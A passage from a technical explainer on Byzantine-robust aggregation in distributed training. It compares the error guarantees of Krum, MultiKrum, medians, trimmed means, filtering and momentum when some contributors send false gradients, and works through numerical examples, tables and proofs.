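| Geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 5.06 | 9 | 36 |
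| Krum | 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 6.56 | 8.74 | 17.5 |
| MultiKrum, m = n − f | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))²/(n − 2f), or Krum's κ if smaller | 2.62 | 5.80 | 17.3 |
| Limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 |

The trimmed mean has the best guarantee when few contributors are dishonest. As the dishonest share approaches one half, Krum and MultiKrum have better guarantees. This is because, with n contributors of whom f are dishonest, their bounds have n − 2f in the denominator, while the other rules' bounds have (n − 2f)².

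These are upper bounds, so a rule may do better than its bound. Earlier papers called some of them tight, meaning that they had the right order of magnitude. *Byzantine Machine Learning* defines a rule's coefficient as κ*, the smallest κ that works, and studies both upper bounds on it and lower bounds, which can be proved with a single example where the rule performs badly.

Suppose Krum receives ten reports, six of them 0 and four of them 1, with f = 3. It returns 0 because the zeros form the larger cluster. If the honest contributors are the four who reported 1 and three of those who reported 0, the squared error is 4/3 of the honest variance, well above the universal limit of 0.75. For even n, the same construction shows that Krum's κ* is at least (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2). This bound also applies to the median, which is 0 for the same reports.

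MultiKrum has a different weakness, which is that it can select every lie and drop honest reports. Suppose f honest contributors report −1, the other n − 2f honest ones report 0, and the f dishonest ones report slightly less than 1. The lies are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so if n > 3f, the server selects the lies and the zeros and drops the −1s. The output is then about as far above 0 as the honest average is below it, so the error is about twice what an output of 0 would give. The squared error is about four times as large, and κ* must be at least 4f/(n − 2f).

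With 10 dishonest contributors out of 100, Krum's κ* therefore lies between 1.20 and 6.56, and MultiKrum's between 0.5 and 2.62. These ranges overlap, so the proofs do not yet show that MultiKrum has the better worst case, although it does better in experiments. MultiKrum's upper bound is loose when f is small. With no dishonest contributors (f = 0) and m = n, MultiKrum is the average and makes no error, but the formula gives κ = 1. *Byzantine Machine Learning* leaves the exact coefficients of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median as open problems.

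Computing time also matters when a model has billions of parameters. For d parameters, the coordinate-wise median takes on the order of d·n steps and the trimmed mean slightly more. Krum takes on the order of d·n² steps because it compares every pair of reports. All three take far fewer steps than the most direct approach, examining every group of n − f reports and keeping the most compact one. With 40 dishonest contributors out of 100, there are more than 10²⁸ such groups.

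### Mixing the reports first

The server can also make the reports more alike before it applies a rule. Allouah and colleagues propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each report with the average of its n − f nearest reports, including itself.

In the example with lies of 30, the seven reports nearest to any honest report, counting itself, are the seven honest ones. Mixing therefore replaces every honest report with 10.43, the average of the honest reports, and every 30 with 19.43. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum then all return 10.43.

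Mixing works because the neighbourhood of an honest report can differ from the honest group by at most f members. Any dishonest report that gets into the neighbourhood is no farther away than the honest report it displaced. After mixing, the average squared distance of the honest contributors' reports from the original honest average is at most 8f/(n − f) times the original variance. A rule with coefficient κ then has a new coefficient of at most

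κ′ = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

Mixing does not replace the need for an honest majority, because the rule that follows still depends on one.

With one dishonest contributor out of 100, mixing lowers the geometric median's proven coefficient from 4.08 to 0.41. With 10 dishonest contributors, the proven coefficient is 5.39 with mixing, slightly worse than 5.06 without it. The factor 8f/(n − f) is below 1 only if f is less than a ninth of n, so the proof guarantees little beyond that. In the ten-report example, the dishonest share is well above a ninth. When the dishonest contributors report 13, mixing moves the median from 11.5 to between 11.6 and 11.9, depending on how the server breaks ties.

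In bucketing, an older alternative, the server shuffles the reports, divides them into buckets of s reports, and passes each bucket's average to the aggregation rule. Averages of several honest reports usually vary less than single reports, but one dishonest report can corrupt a whole bucket. If all f dishonest reports fall into different buckets, the dishonest share rises from f/n to s·f/n. An honest majority of buckets is therefore certain only if s is less than n/(2f).

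Ten reports with three lies cannot meet that condition even with buckets of two, because a random shuffle has a 2/3 probability of putting the lies into three different buckets, which corrupts three of the five. With 10 dishonest contributors out of 100, buckets of up to four meet the condition. Even then, bucketing reduces the variance only on average over many shuffles. If a shuffle happens to put identical reports together, averaging them changes nothing, and an attacker can do the most damage in those rounds.

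Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods by training a network to recognise handwritten digits, with 17 contributors, four of them dishonest. The honest contributors held very different mixes of digits. Training without dishonest contributors reached 98% accuracy. The table shows the lowest accuracy of each combination across five attacks:

| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
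|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

The lowest accuracy is the right figure to compare, since an attacker can choose the attack. Krum alone reached 87% against one attack and 10%, no better than guessing, against another. Almost a quarter of the contributors were dishonest, and the proof guarantees an improvement only when fewer than a ninth are, so mixing helped much more than the theory guarantees. The tests covered only five attacks, though, and a better one might lower these figures.

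### Choosing a value for f

f appears in the guarantees for the median and the geometric median but not in their formulas. The other methods cannot run without a value for f, which determines how many reports the trimmed mean removes, how many neighbours Krum counts, and how many reports the server averages in MultiKrum and in mixing.

The server cannot tell from the reports alone how many contributors could be faulty or hostile. If seven reports are near 10 and three are 30, the three could come from liars or from honest contributors with unusual data. The server therefore has to rely on some outside judgement of that number.

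If the assumed f is too low, several of the rules lose all protection. If the server sets f = 2 in the example, the trimmed mean removes only two of the three 30s and returns 14.3. MultiKrum with m = n − f must average eight reports, but only seven are honest, so it includes a 30 and returns 12.9. If the lies were a million instead of 30, both outputs would exceed 100,000. Krum returns 13, the honest report closest to the lies. With f = 0, Krum would count every report and fail against the attack with two reports of 1,000.

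Mixing with f = 2 can even make a safe rule unsafe. Each honest report's neighbourhood contains eight reports, and because only seven reports are honest, at least one of the eight is a lie. If each lie is a million, mixing turns all seven honest reports into about 125,000, and the median of the mixed reports is also about 125,000. Without mixing, the median would be 11.5.

Overestimating f is much safer than underestimating it, as long as the assumed value stays below n/2. The inequality then holds for every group of n − f honest contributors, and averaging over those groups shows that it holds for all the honest contributors together, with the same κ. But κ still depends on the assumed f, even if nobody is dishonest. In the ten-report example, going from f = 3 to f = 4 raises the trimmed mean's proven coefficient from 7.9 to 36 and Krum's from 10.2 to 17.5. The server also discards more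 honest reports, which can reduce accuracy when there is no attack. At f = 4, the highest value possible with ten contributors, the trimmed mean keeps only the two middle values in each coordinate and is identical to the median.

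## Does the bound hold for models with very many parameters?

None of the coefficients proved so far depends on d, the number of parameters. But the robustness coefficient κ multiplies the variance of the honest reports, which is a sum over coordinates, so the bound can still grow with d. If honest reports have a variance of 1 in each of a million coordinates, their total variance is a million and they typically lie 1,000 from their average. With κ = 0.01, the bound allows a squared error of 10,000, which is an error of length 100.

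### How small errors add up

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard calculation. Suppose honest reports follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around the true gradient, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, and there are enough reports to make chance errors negligible. A rule that treats each coordinate separately can then be off by about δ, the dishonest share, in every coordinate. With d parameters, the squared length of the error is the sum of d squares, so its length is about δ√d. For a dishonest share of 10% and a million parameters, that is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.

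The median does slightly worse. If the dishonest tenth of reports is above the median in some coordinate, 55.6% of the honest values are below it, since 0.9 × 55.6% is half of all reports. This puts the median 0.14 standard deviations too high. The same error in each of a million coordinates adds up to a Euclidean distance of 140 standard deviations.

Dishonest reports do not have to look extreme to cause errors. Suppose each dishonest contributor sends the true gradient with 1 added to every entry. No single entry is unusual, and the whole vector is 1,000 from the true gradient, about as far away as a typical honest report. The median is then off by 140, and the plain average by exactly 100.

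The result depends on noise of similar size in every coordinate. If honest reports disagreed in only 100 of the million coordinates and matched exactly in the rest, the same calculation would give an error of about 1. An error of 100 hardly affects a gradient of length 10,000, but it can reverse one of length 50.

### Medians in many dimensions

Some extensions of the median to vectors have a breakdown point that falls as d grows. One is the Tukey median, which is the point with the greatest depth. A point's depth is the smallest share of reports that any flat cut through it (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) leaves on one side, counting reports on the cut. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, proved that the Tukey median's breakdown point is at least 1/(d + 1), and can be as high as 1/3 if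 the honest data are symmetric.

Both figures come from comparing depths. A point outside the region that the honest reports span has a depth of at most δ, because some cut has no honest report on the point's side. By a theorem of geometry, some point has a depth of at least 1/(d + 1), whatever the reports are, so if δ is below 1/(d + 1), the deepest point lies inside that region. If the honest reports are symmetric about a centre, every cut through the centre has at least half of them on each side. The centre's depth is then at least (1 − δ)/2, which exceeds δ when δ is below 1/3.

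Without symmetry, a model with a million parameters is guaranteed to withstand only about one dishonest contributor in a million. Donoho and Gasko also found that various methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have breakdown points no higher than 1/(d + 1).

The geometric median keeps a breakdown point of 1/2 in any dimension, but its error grows with √d. Suppose the dishonest reports all lie far away in one direction. Since distance does not change how hard a report pulls, their combined strength is δ. The honest reports surround the true gradient at a distance of about √d, and their pulls cancel there. If the geometric median moves a distance D towards the lies, each honest report pulls it back with a strength of about D/√d. The pulls balance when

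(1 − δ) · D/√d = δ, or D = δ√d / (1 − δ)

which is 111 in the example. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, proved that the error does grow in this way.

For Gaussian data, the Tukey median's squared error from dishonesty is of order δ², compared with δ²d for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians (Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan, 2022, *Nearly minimax robust estimator of the mean vector*). But the best known algorithms for computing the Tukey median take time that grows exponentially with d.

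### Why a shift must raise the variance

In 2016 Diakonikolas's group and Lai's group independently found efficient methods that largely remove the error bound's dependence on the number of parameters, d. Both methods use the fact that dishonest contributors can shift the average far only by pushing in a common direction, which raises the variance in that direction.

Pick any direction and record how far along it each report lies, so that each report becomes one number. Let g be the gap between the dishonest average and the honest average. Then

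shift of the overall average = δg

overall variance = (1 − δ) · honest variance + δ · dishonest variance + δ(1 − δ)g²

No term in the second line is negative, so the last one cannot exceed the overall variance, V. Substituting g = shift/δ gives

shift² ≤ δ/(1 − δ) · V

In the example, where each lie adds 1 to every entry, g is 1,000 along the direction in which all the entries rise together. The variance in that direction is about 90,000, whereas honest reports alone would give 1. Checking each entry separately would miss the lies, because the variance of each entry is 0.99, slightly lower than without them. If the server finds that the variance is at most 9 in every direction, a dishonest tenth cannot have shifted the average by more than 1.

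Lies scattered in random directions would pass this check, but they mostly cancel one another out. The server needs to detect only the "consequential outliers" (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*).

### The spectral filter

The method from Diakonikolas's group, known as filtering, repeats this check until the reports pass it:

1. Compute the average of the reports and their covariance matrix, a d × d table that determines the variance in every direction.
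2. Find the direction with the largest variance (the matrix's top eigenvector).
3. If that variance is not much larger than honest reports would produce, return the average.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each report is from the average along that direction, and remove the most distant reports or reduce their weight.
5. Return to step 1 with the reports that remain.

Step 4 will sometimes remove honest reports. In one version, the server takes the most distant fraction δ of the reports and removes each with a probability proportional to its squared distance. When the variance is well above the honest level, most of the excess comes from dishonest reports, so on average the server removes at least as many dishonest reports as honest ones. Diakonikolas and Kane show that, with a probability of at least 2/3, enough honest reports remain after every round. The server always removes the most distant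 report in each round, so the process must end.

Let σ² be the largest variance of the honest reports in any direction. By the same algebra as before, removing any tenth of them moves their average by at most σ/3.

The final error is of order √δ · σ and does not depend on d. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor if it assumes only that bound on the variance of the honest reports. Suppose a share δ of the reports are at σ/√δ in some direction and the rest are at 0. The true average is √δ · σ in that direction if every report is honest, and 0 if the distant reports are dishonest. The server cannot distinguish these cases, so its error in one of them is at least half of √δ · σ. Stronger assumptions allow a smaller error. For Gaussian noise, filtering achieves an error of order δ√(log(1/δ)) · σ.

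This is consistent with the earlier result that κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule, because the proof used honest reports that differ in only one direction, where the largest variance and the total variance are the same. Filtering has the advantage when the noise is spread over many directions.

Lai and colleagues instead start from the directions with the least variance. The direction of largest variance may be one in which the average is accurate, because two lies placed far out on opposite sides of the average raise the variance without shifting the average. Their method first discards or discounts extreme reports, which limits the total variance that lies can add, so lies cannot greatly inflate the variance in more than half of the directions. In the half with the least variance, the plain average is accurate enough to keep. The method repeats the procedure on the other half until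 one dimension is left, where it takes the median. A million dimensions need about 20 halvings. The error grows with √(log d), where d is the number of dimensions. For a million dimensions, √(log d) is about 3.7, compared with 1,000 for √d. On a laptop, a problem with 500 dimensions and 5,000 reports took a couple of seconds.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, tested filtering on artificial data with 100 to 400 dimensions and a dishonest share of 10%. Its error was almost the same as that of averaging only the honest points, while the errors of the plain average and the geometric median kept growing with the dimension. They also tried a related filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. A two-dimensional plot of these data resembles a map of Europe. Adding false points destroyed the map, and filtering largely restored it,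 but the filter also removed the data of some real people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data were from Turkey, so they resembled outliers.

### How many reports the filter needs, and how many lies it tolerates

The dimension-free error requires a great many reports. For noise of bounded variance, the 2017 paper's theorem requires on the order of (d/δ) · log d reports, where d is the number of parameters and δ is the dishonest share. With a million parameters and a dishonest share of 10%, d/δ alone is 10 million. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also requires the number of contributors to grow in proportion to d, even though the server in its setting has clean data of its own.

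When there are fewer reports than parameters, σ depends on d. Suppose there are 100 contributors, 90 of them honest, and a million parameters, each with noise of variance 1. The 90 honest reports can differ from their average in at most 89 independent directions, and their total variance is about a million, so the variance in at least one direction exceeds 11,000. That makes σ at least 105, and √δ · σ about 33 instead of the 0.3 it would be if σ were 1. Even without lies, the average of 90 honest reports would typically be about 105 from the true gradient.

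Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters but was trained with only about 17 updates per round, so the dimension-free bound is of little use for runs like this. The bound is more relevant to small models, or to a server that computes a separate gradient for each of millions of data points.

The share of dishonest contributors that the proofs tolerate has risen over time. According to the 2017 paper, the original algorithms tolerated only a very small share, and a naive implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases. *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020) raised the breakdown point of filtering to 1/2, assuming only bounded variance. Bateni and colleagues also reach 1/2 by combining filtering with Lai's repeated reduction of the dimension, but the server must know the covariance of the honest reports at least approximately.

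Again, a breakdown point of 1/2 gives little information about the size of the error when the dishonest share is just below 1/2. In one version of filtering, the server stops once the largest variance falls below a multiple of the honest noise that includes the factor 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)², where δ is the dishonest share. This factor is 2.8 at a dishonest share of 10%, 30 at 40%, and 2,550 at 49%.

### Large errors in a single coordinate

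Rules that select reports by distance, such as Krum, have another weakness when a model has many parameters. Two vectors can be the same distance apart whether they differ slightly in every coordinate or greatly in one. With unit noise in a million coordinates, two honest reports are typically about 1,400 apart, almost entirely because of small differences. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed that a dishonest report can stay close to the honest ones overall while having an error of order √d in a single coordinate, where d is the number of parameters. In the paper's image recognition experiments, training under such rules could converge to useless models. This is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee only that training converges.

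Their remedy, Bulyan, adds a check on each coordinate and has two steps:

1. Run a rule such as Krum repeatedly, setting aside the selected report each time, until n − 2f reports have been chosen.
2. In each coordinate, find the median of the chosen reports and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so its first step chooses at least 2f + 3 reports. At most f of these are dishonest, so the median in every coordinate lies between honest values. The second step has at least three values to average. Bulyan tolerates fewer dishonest contributors than Krum, at most 24 out of 100, where Krum's best proof allows 49.

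El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Bulyan reduces an attacker's leeway in any one coordinate to order 1/√d. They assume a fixed limit on the total noise, which, if spread evenly, is also of order 1/√d per coordinate. Bulyan therefore keeps each coordinate's error comparable to its noise, which rules out a single huge error. Small errors across all the coordinates can still add up, as they do for the median.

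### Rates and costs in distributed training

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) worked out how these differences affect a trained model in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*. They assume that each of n contributors holds N data points from the same source, and that the training error is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The table shows their bounds on the squared distance between the trained parameters and the best ones, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Each bound is the sum of a part due to dishonesty and a part due to limited data.

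| Rule | Part due to dishonesty | Part due to limited data | Breakdown point | Server's steps per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean | δd/N | d²/(nN) | 1/2 | nd |
| Filtering | δ/N | d²/(nN) | 1/2 | δn²d³ |
| Filtering after bucketing | δ/N | d/(nN) | not fully determined | δn²d³ |
| Limit for any method | δ/N | d/(nN) | 1/2 | – |

With 1,000 contributors holding 10,000 data points each, a model with 10,000 parameters and a dishonest share of 10%, the part of the bound due to dishonesty is 0.1 for the median and 0.00001 for filtering. Bucketing, which first averages random groups of reports, reduces the part due to limited data from 10 to 0.001. Filtering after bucketing therefore comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit, though its proof may not cover all dishonest shares up to one half. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, whose training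 error is not bowl-shaped.

In the same example, the median takes about 10⁷ steps per round and this form of filtering about 10¹⁷. Memory is also a problem, because the covariance matrix for a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries.

Zhu and colleagues note that faster algorithms can run in about nd steps, little more than it takes to read the reports. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) reaches that speed with RandEigen, which uses a randomised method to approximate the direction of largest variance. RandEigen also needs no advance estimate of the honest variance, because it stops when further filtering makes little difference. It ran about 15 times faster than earlier filtering at 1,000 dimensions, and more than 300 times faster above 8,000. It countered all ten attacks tested and reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points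 when there was no attack. The proof assumes a dishonest share below 1/12, although the method still worked in experiments at 20%.

*Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) uses RandEigen but has to divide large layers of the network into parts and filter each part separately. This brings back some of the dependence on dimension, because equal errors in 1,000 separate parts combine into an error vector about 32 times as long as the error in one part.

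For rules based on distances, including Krum, the geometric median and Bulyan, the server can save time by compressing the reports. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies every report by the same random matrix, which shortens the vectors but roughly preserves the distances between them. The server uses the short vectors to decide how much weight each report gets, then applies those weights to the full reports. With 100 contributors, vectors of about 8,000 numbers are enough to keep every squared distance within 50% of its true value with 99% probability, however many parameters the model has. The bound on the squared error triples at that setting, but longer vectors reduce this increase. The method does not work for the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, because compression mixes the coordinates. It also does not change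 how the underlying rule depends on dimension, so the geometric median becomes much faster to compute but its error still grows with √d.

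## What does the guarantee promise about the trained model?

The robustness coefficient κ limits the server's error in one round. As long as the variance of the honest gradients stays below a fixed limit, the guarantee extends to the whole training run, which can have many thousands of rounds. Training then brings the model close to a point where small changes no longer reduce its average error on the honest contributors' data. How close it gets depends on κ and on how much the honest gradients differ.

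### From one round to a whole run

Researchers call a model's error on data its loss, which keeps it apart from the server's error in combining reports. Let g be the gradient of the average loss over the honest contributors' data, and let R be the vector that the aggregation rule returns. The simplest version of the theorem makes three assumptions:

- Every honest contributor computes its gradient on all its data, so chance plays no part.
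- The variance of the honest gradients is at most G², whatever the model's parameters are.
- The loss is smooth, which means that moving the parameters a distance s changes the gradient by at most L·s, for some fixed number L.

With a step size of 1/L, the average of ‖g‖² over T rounds is then at most

κG² + 2L · (starting loss − lowest possible loss) / T

The proof follows the loss from round to round. By smoothness, subtracting R/L from the parameters changes the loss by at most

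−g·R/L + ‖R‖²/(2L) = (‖R − g‖² − ‖g‖²) / (2L)

where g·R is the dot product of the two vectors. The loss therefore falls in every round in which the server's error, ‖R − g‖, is smaller than the length of g. Since the robustness condition keeps the squared error at or below κG², each round lowers the loss by at least (‖g‖² − κG²)/(2L), where a negative value allows a rise. The total fall over T rounds cannot exceed the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Adding up the T inequalities and rearranging gives the theorem.

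The argument uses only the size of the server's error, not its cause. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* therefore treats robust training as ordinary gradient descent with an inexact gradient.

The server cannot compute the honest gradient g, so it cannot identify the round in which g was shortest. Instead, Allouah and colleagues have it return the parameters from the round in which R was shortest. They prove that, at those parameters, ‖g‖² is at most 4κG² + 4L · (starting loss − lowest possible loss)/T.

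### The error floor

Suppose 10 of 100 contributors are dishonest and the server uses the trimmed mean, whose proven κ is then 0.84. Let G² be 1, L be 10, and the starting loss be 2 above the lowest possible loss. The part of the bound that depends on T is 40/T, which is 0.04 after 1,000 rounds and 0.004 after 10,000. The other part, the error floor, stays at 0.84 however long training runs. Once the honest gradient is small enough, dishonest contributors may be able to cancel it.

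A model with one parameter, w, shows where training stops. Contributor i has the loss ½(w − aᵢ)², which has gradient w − aᵢ and is lowest at w = aᵢ. The aᵢ are the ten reports used earlier, with honest values of 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 13 and three dishonest values of 30. The median of the gradients is w − 11.5, so training with the median settles at 11.5, while the average honest loss is lowest at 10.43. The honest gradient at 11.5 is 1.07, and its square is 0.45 times the honest variance, the same ratio as in a single round. Further rounds repeat the same error. The theorem allows a much larger error, since the median's proven κ is 12.25 here.

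No other method can remove the floor. Let the aᵢ be the f ones and n − f zeros from the earlier proof that κ is at least f/(n − 2f). The best w is then either 0 or f/(n − f), depending on who is honest, and the server cannot tell which. In one of the two cases, its final w is off by at least half the distance between them. Taking G² as the honest variance in the case where the ones are honest,

‖g‖² ≥ f/(4(n − 2f)) · G²

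With 10 dishonest contributors out of 100, this is 0.031 G². Allouah and colleagues give the general limit as a constant times (f/n)G². The trimmed mean has a bound of the same order if the dishonest share stays well below one half, and nearest-neighbour mixing gives other rules such a bound too.

If G is 0, all honest contributors would compute identical gradients, and the floor disappears for any finite κ. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) shows that the breakdown point can be below one half when the differences between honest gradients have no fixed limit.

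A model can still be poor when the gradient of its loss is zero. If the loss is bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least μ in every direction, then at a point with gradient g the loss is within ‖g‖²/(2μ) of its minimum. But a neural network's loss has many points where the gradient is zero, some far above the minimum, and training could end at any of them without contradicting the theorem.

### The effect of limited data

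Contributors who draw their data from the same source still hold different samples of it. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out what this does to the final model. In their setting, each of n contributors holds N data points and computes its gradient on all of them in every round. For a bowl-shaped loss and the trimmed mean, the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones is of order

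δ/√N + 1/√(nN)

This leaves out logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. "Best" here means best on fresh data from the source, so the result applies beyond the training data.

A gradient computed from N data points has a typical error proportional to 1/√N. Dishonest contributors can alter their gradients by about that much and the change will look like ordinary sampling error. If they make up a share δ of all contributors, they can shift the result by about δ/√N. The term 1/√(nN) is the error that would remain if everyone were honest. Yin and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, showing that if the data are Gaussian, every method has at least some fixed probability of an error of this order.

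The part of the error due to dishonesty grows with δ, while the earlier limit for noise of bounded variance grew with √δ. The better rate depends on stronger assumptions. The proof for the trimmed mean requires extreme gradient values to be exponentially rare. The proof for the median requires only a limit on skewness (how lopsided the values are), but the error has an additional term of order 1/N because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its average.

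The table gives the three terms for a dishonest share of 10%, omitting constants:

| Contributors (n) | Data points each (N) | Due to dishonesty, δ/√N | Due to limited data, 1/√(nN) | Extra term for the median, 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

In the top row, dishonesty doubles the error of the trimmed mean, from 0.001 to 0.002. A contributor training alone on its own 10,000 points would have an error of about 0.01, so it still benefits from taking part. Recruiting 100 times as many contributors with the same dishonest share would not change the part of the error due to dishonesty.

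The bottom row has the same million data points as the top row, spread over more contributors, and the part of the error due to dishonesty is ten times as large. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) finds a bound of the same form for a type of classifier and also concludes that spreading a fixed amount of data over more contributors can make robustness harder to achieve. Dishonesty leaves the order of the error unchanged only if δ is at most about 1/√n, which is 10% for 100 contributors and 1% for 10,000.

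Yin and colleagues tested the rules on handwritten digits with 40 machines, two of which had false labels in which every 0 became a 9, every 1 an 8, and so on. These two machines computed their gradients correctly from the false labels, so the gradients did not look extreme. A simple classifier reached 88.0% accuracy without the false labels. When the false labels were included, accuracy was 76.8% with the average, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

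### Small shifts that add up

In large training runs, each contributor usually computes its gradient on a small random sample of its data in each round, so honest reports differ even if everyone holds the same data. This sampling noise, with variance σ², counts towards the variance in the robustness condition, so the proof above leaves a floor of about κσ² even when G is 0.

Dishonest contributors can keep such a floor in place. Suppose a tenth of 1,000 contributors are dishonest and always report values at the high end of the honest noise. As calculated earlier, this shifts the median up by 0.14 standard deviations. Chance alone moves it by about 0.04 standard deviations in a typical round. Over 100 rounds, the chance errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.4 standard deviations, while the shift is always in the same direction and adds up to 14. The model drifts until the honest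 gradient is large enough to balance the shift.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that, with enough contributors, every method that ignores who sent which report has this weakness. These methods include the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan when the server applies them to each round separately. For some bowl-shaped losses with curvature μ, the final loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of order δσ²/μ, however long training continues.

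Suppose the earlier example, in which a few reports are large and the rest are zero, repeats over many rounds. Each honest contributor might draw a large gradient one time in ten, or the same tenth of the contributors might lie every time. In any single round, the list of numbers would look the same either way. A server that keeps a record for each contributor can soon tell the two cases apart, because honest large gradients come from different contributors each time.

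### Averaging over time

*Learning from History* repairs the proof with momentum, a standard technique in machine learning. Instead of its latest gradient, each honest contributor sends a running average:

new average = β · old average + (1 − β) · new gradient

If β is 0.9, this covers roughly the last ten gradients. Averaging eventually reduces the variance of independent noise to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its original value, which is 1/19 for β = 0.9 and 1/199 for β = 0.99. Averaging does not shrink a constant shift, so the shift stands out more unless the dishonest contributors make it smaller. In the example, the shift they can give the median falls from 0.14 to 0.03 of the original standard deviation for β = 0.9, and to 0.01 for β = 0.99.

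A longer average also includes gradients from older versions of the model, which may no longer be accurate. The proof handles this by taking smaller steps as β approaches 1. It also requires an aggregation rule whose squared error shrinks in proportion to the dishonest share. If all honest contributors draw on the same data, the average squared gradient over T rounds is then of order

σ · √((1/n + δ)/T)

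which falls to zero as training continues. The guarantee has a price in speed. With 1,000 honest contributors, the quantity in the inner brackets is 0.001. If a tenth are dishonest, it is 0.101, about what ten honest contributors would give. By this bound, the server then needs about 100 times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy.

In experiments with 25 contributors and small photographs, *Learning from History* found that momentum generally improved all five aggregation rules tested. Momentum does not remove the floor caused by lasting differences between honest contributors, because averaging a contributor's gradients over time does not make its data more like the others'. When Allouah and colleagues extended their theorem to momentum, the part due to sampling noise shrank as 1/√T, but a floor of order κG² remained.

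Newer methods reduce the noise faster. In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, Li, Liu and Yi (2026) have each contributor take a running average of its running average, which nearly halves the variance again when β is close to 1. The number of rounds needed to bring the gradient's length down to ε then grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as many rounds. An additional correction for noise reduces the growth to 1/ε³, so halving ε takes 8 times as many rounds. The error floor of these methods is also of order κG².

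Momentum helps only if the dishonest contributors stay the same. If different ones can be dishonest in each round, the lower bound in *Learning from History* applies to every method, because a contributor's past behavior no longer shows whether it is honest now. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) demonstrates this in an experiment where three contributors use momentum over 3,000 rounds. When the dishonest role passed from one to another, false gradients entered several running averages and training drifted away from the best parameters, with stronger attacks causing more drift. Registering participants can stop one contributor from posing as another, but an attacker can still take over different machines at different times.

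### The cost when everyone is honest

Robust rules discard or discount unusual reports, including some honest ones. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and that a rule's worst-case error when every contributor is honest grows with the number of dishonest contributors it can tolerate.

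The example with zeros and ones shows why. Write f̂ for the number of dishonest contributors that the server prepares for, and f for the actual number. If n − f̂ reports are 0 and f̂ are 1, the rule must return 0, because the zeros could be the whole honest group. Now suppose that all the ones are honest and the f dishonest contributors are among the zeros. The honest average is f̂/(n − f), and dividing its square by the honest variance gives

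κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that the best possible error grows in proportion to this expression, as long as f̂ is not too low. If nobody is dishonest, it is f̂/(n − f̂). The table gives its value for 100 contributors:

| Dishonest contributors the server prepares for (f̂) | Smallest guaranteed κ if nobody is dishonest | Smallest guaranteed κ if 10 are dishonest |
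|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 1.20 |

A server that prepares for 49 dishonest contributors out of 100 may therefore make a squared error almost as large as the variance among honest contributions even when all 100 are honest, while the plain average would make no error in that case.

Yang and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by training an image classifier with no dishonest contributors but very different data on each machine. Accuracy was about 89% with the plain average. It fell to about 40% with MultiKrum set to tolerate seven dishonest contributors, and to 10% with the trimmed mean at the same setting, which is no better than guessing among the ten classes. The loss was much smaller when the machines held similar data.

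Accuracy can also suffer when every machine draws its data from the same source. *Learning from History* trained a digit classifier on 16 such machines, all honest. Half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on, and each machine used a single image per round. With the median, the geometric median or Krum, accuracy stopped at 75%, the share of the two most common digits. Most gradients in any round came from those two digits, so the rules treated gradients from other digits as outliers. The trimmed mean did not have this limit.

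### The effect on unseen examples

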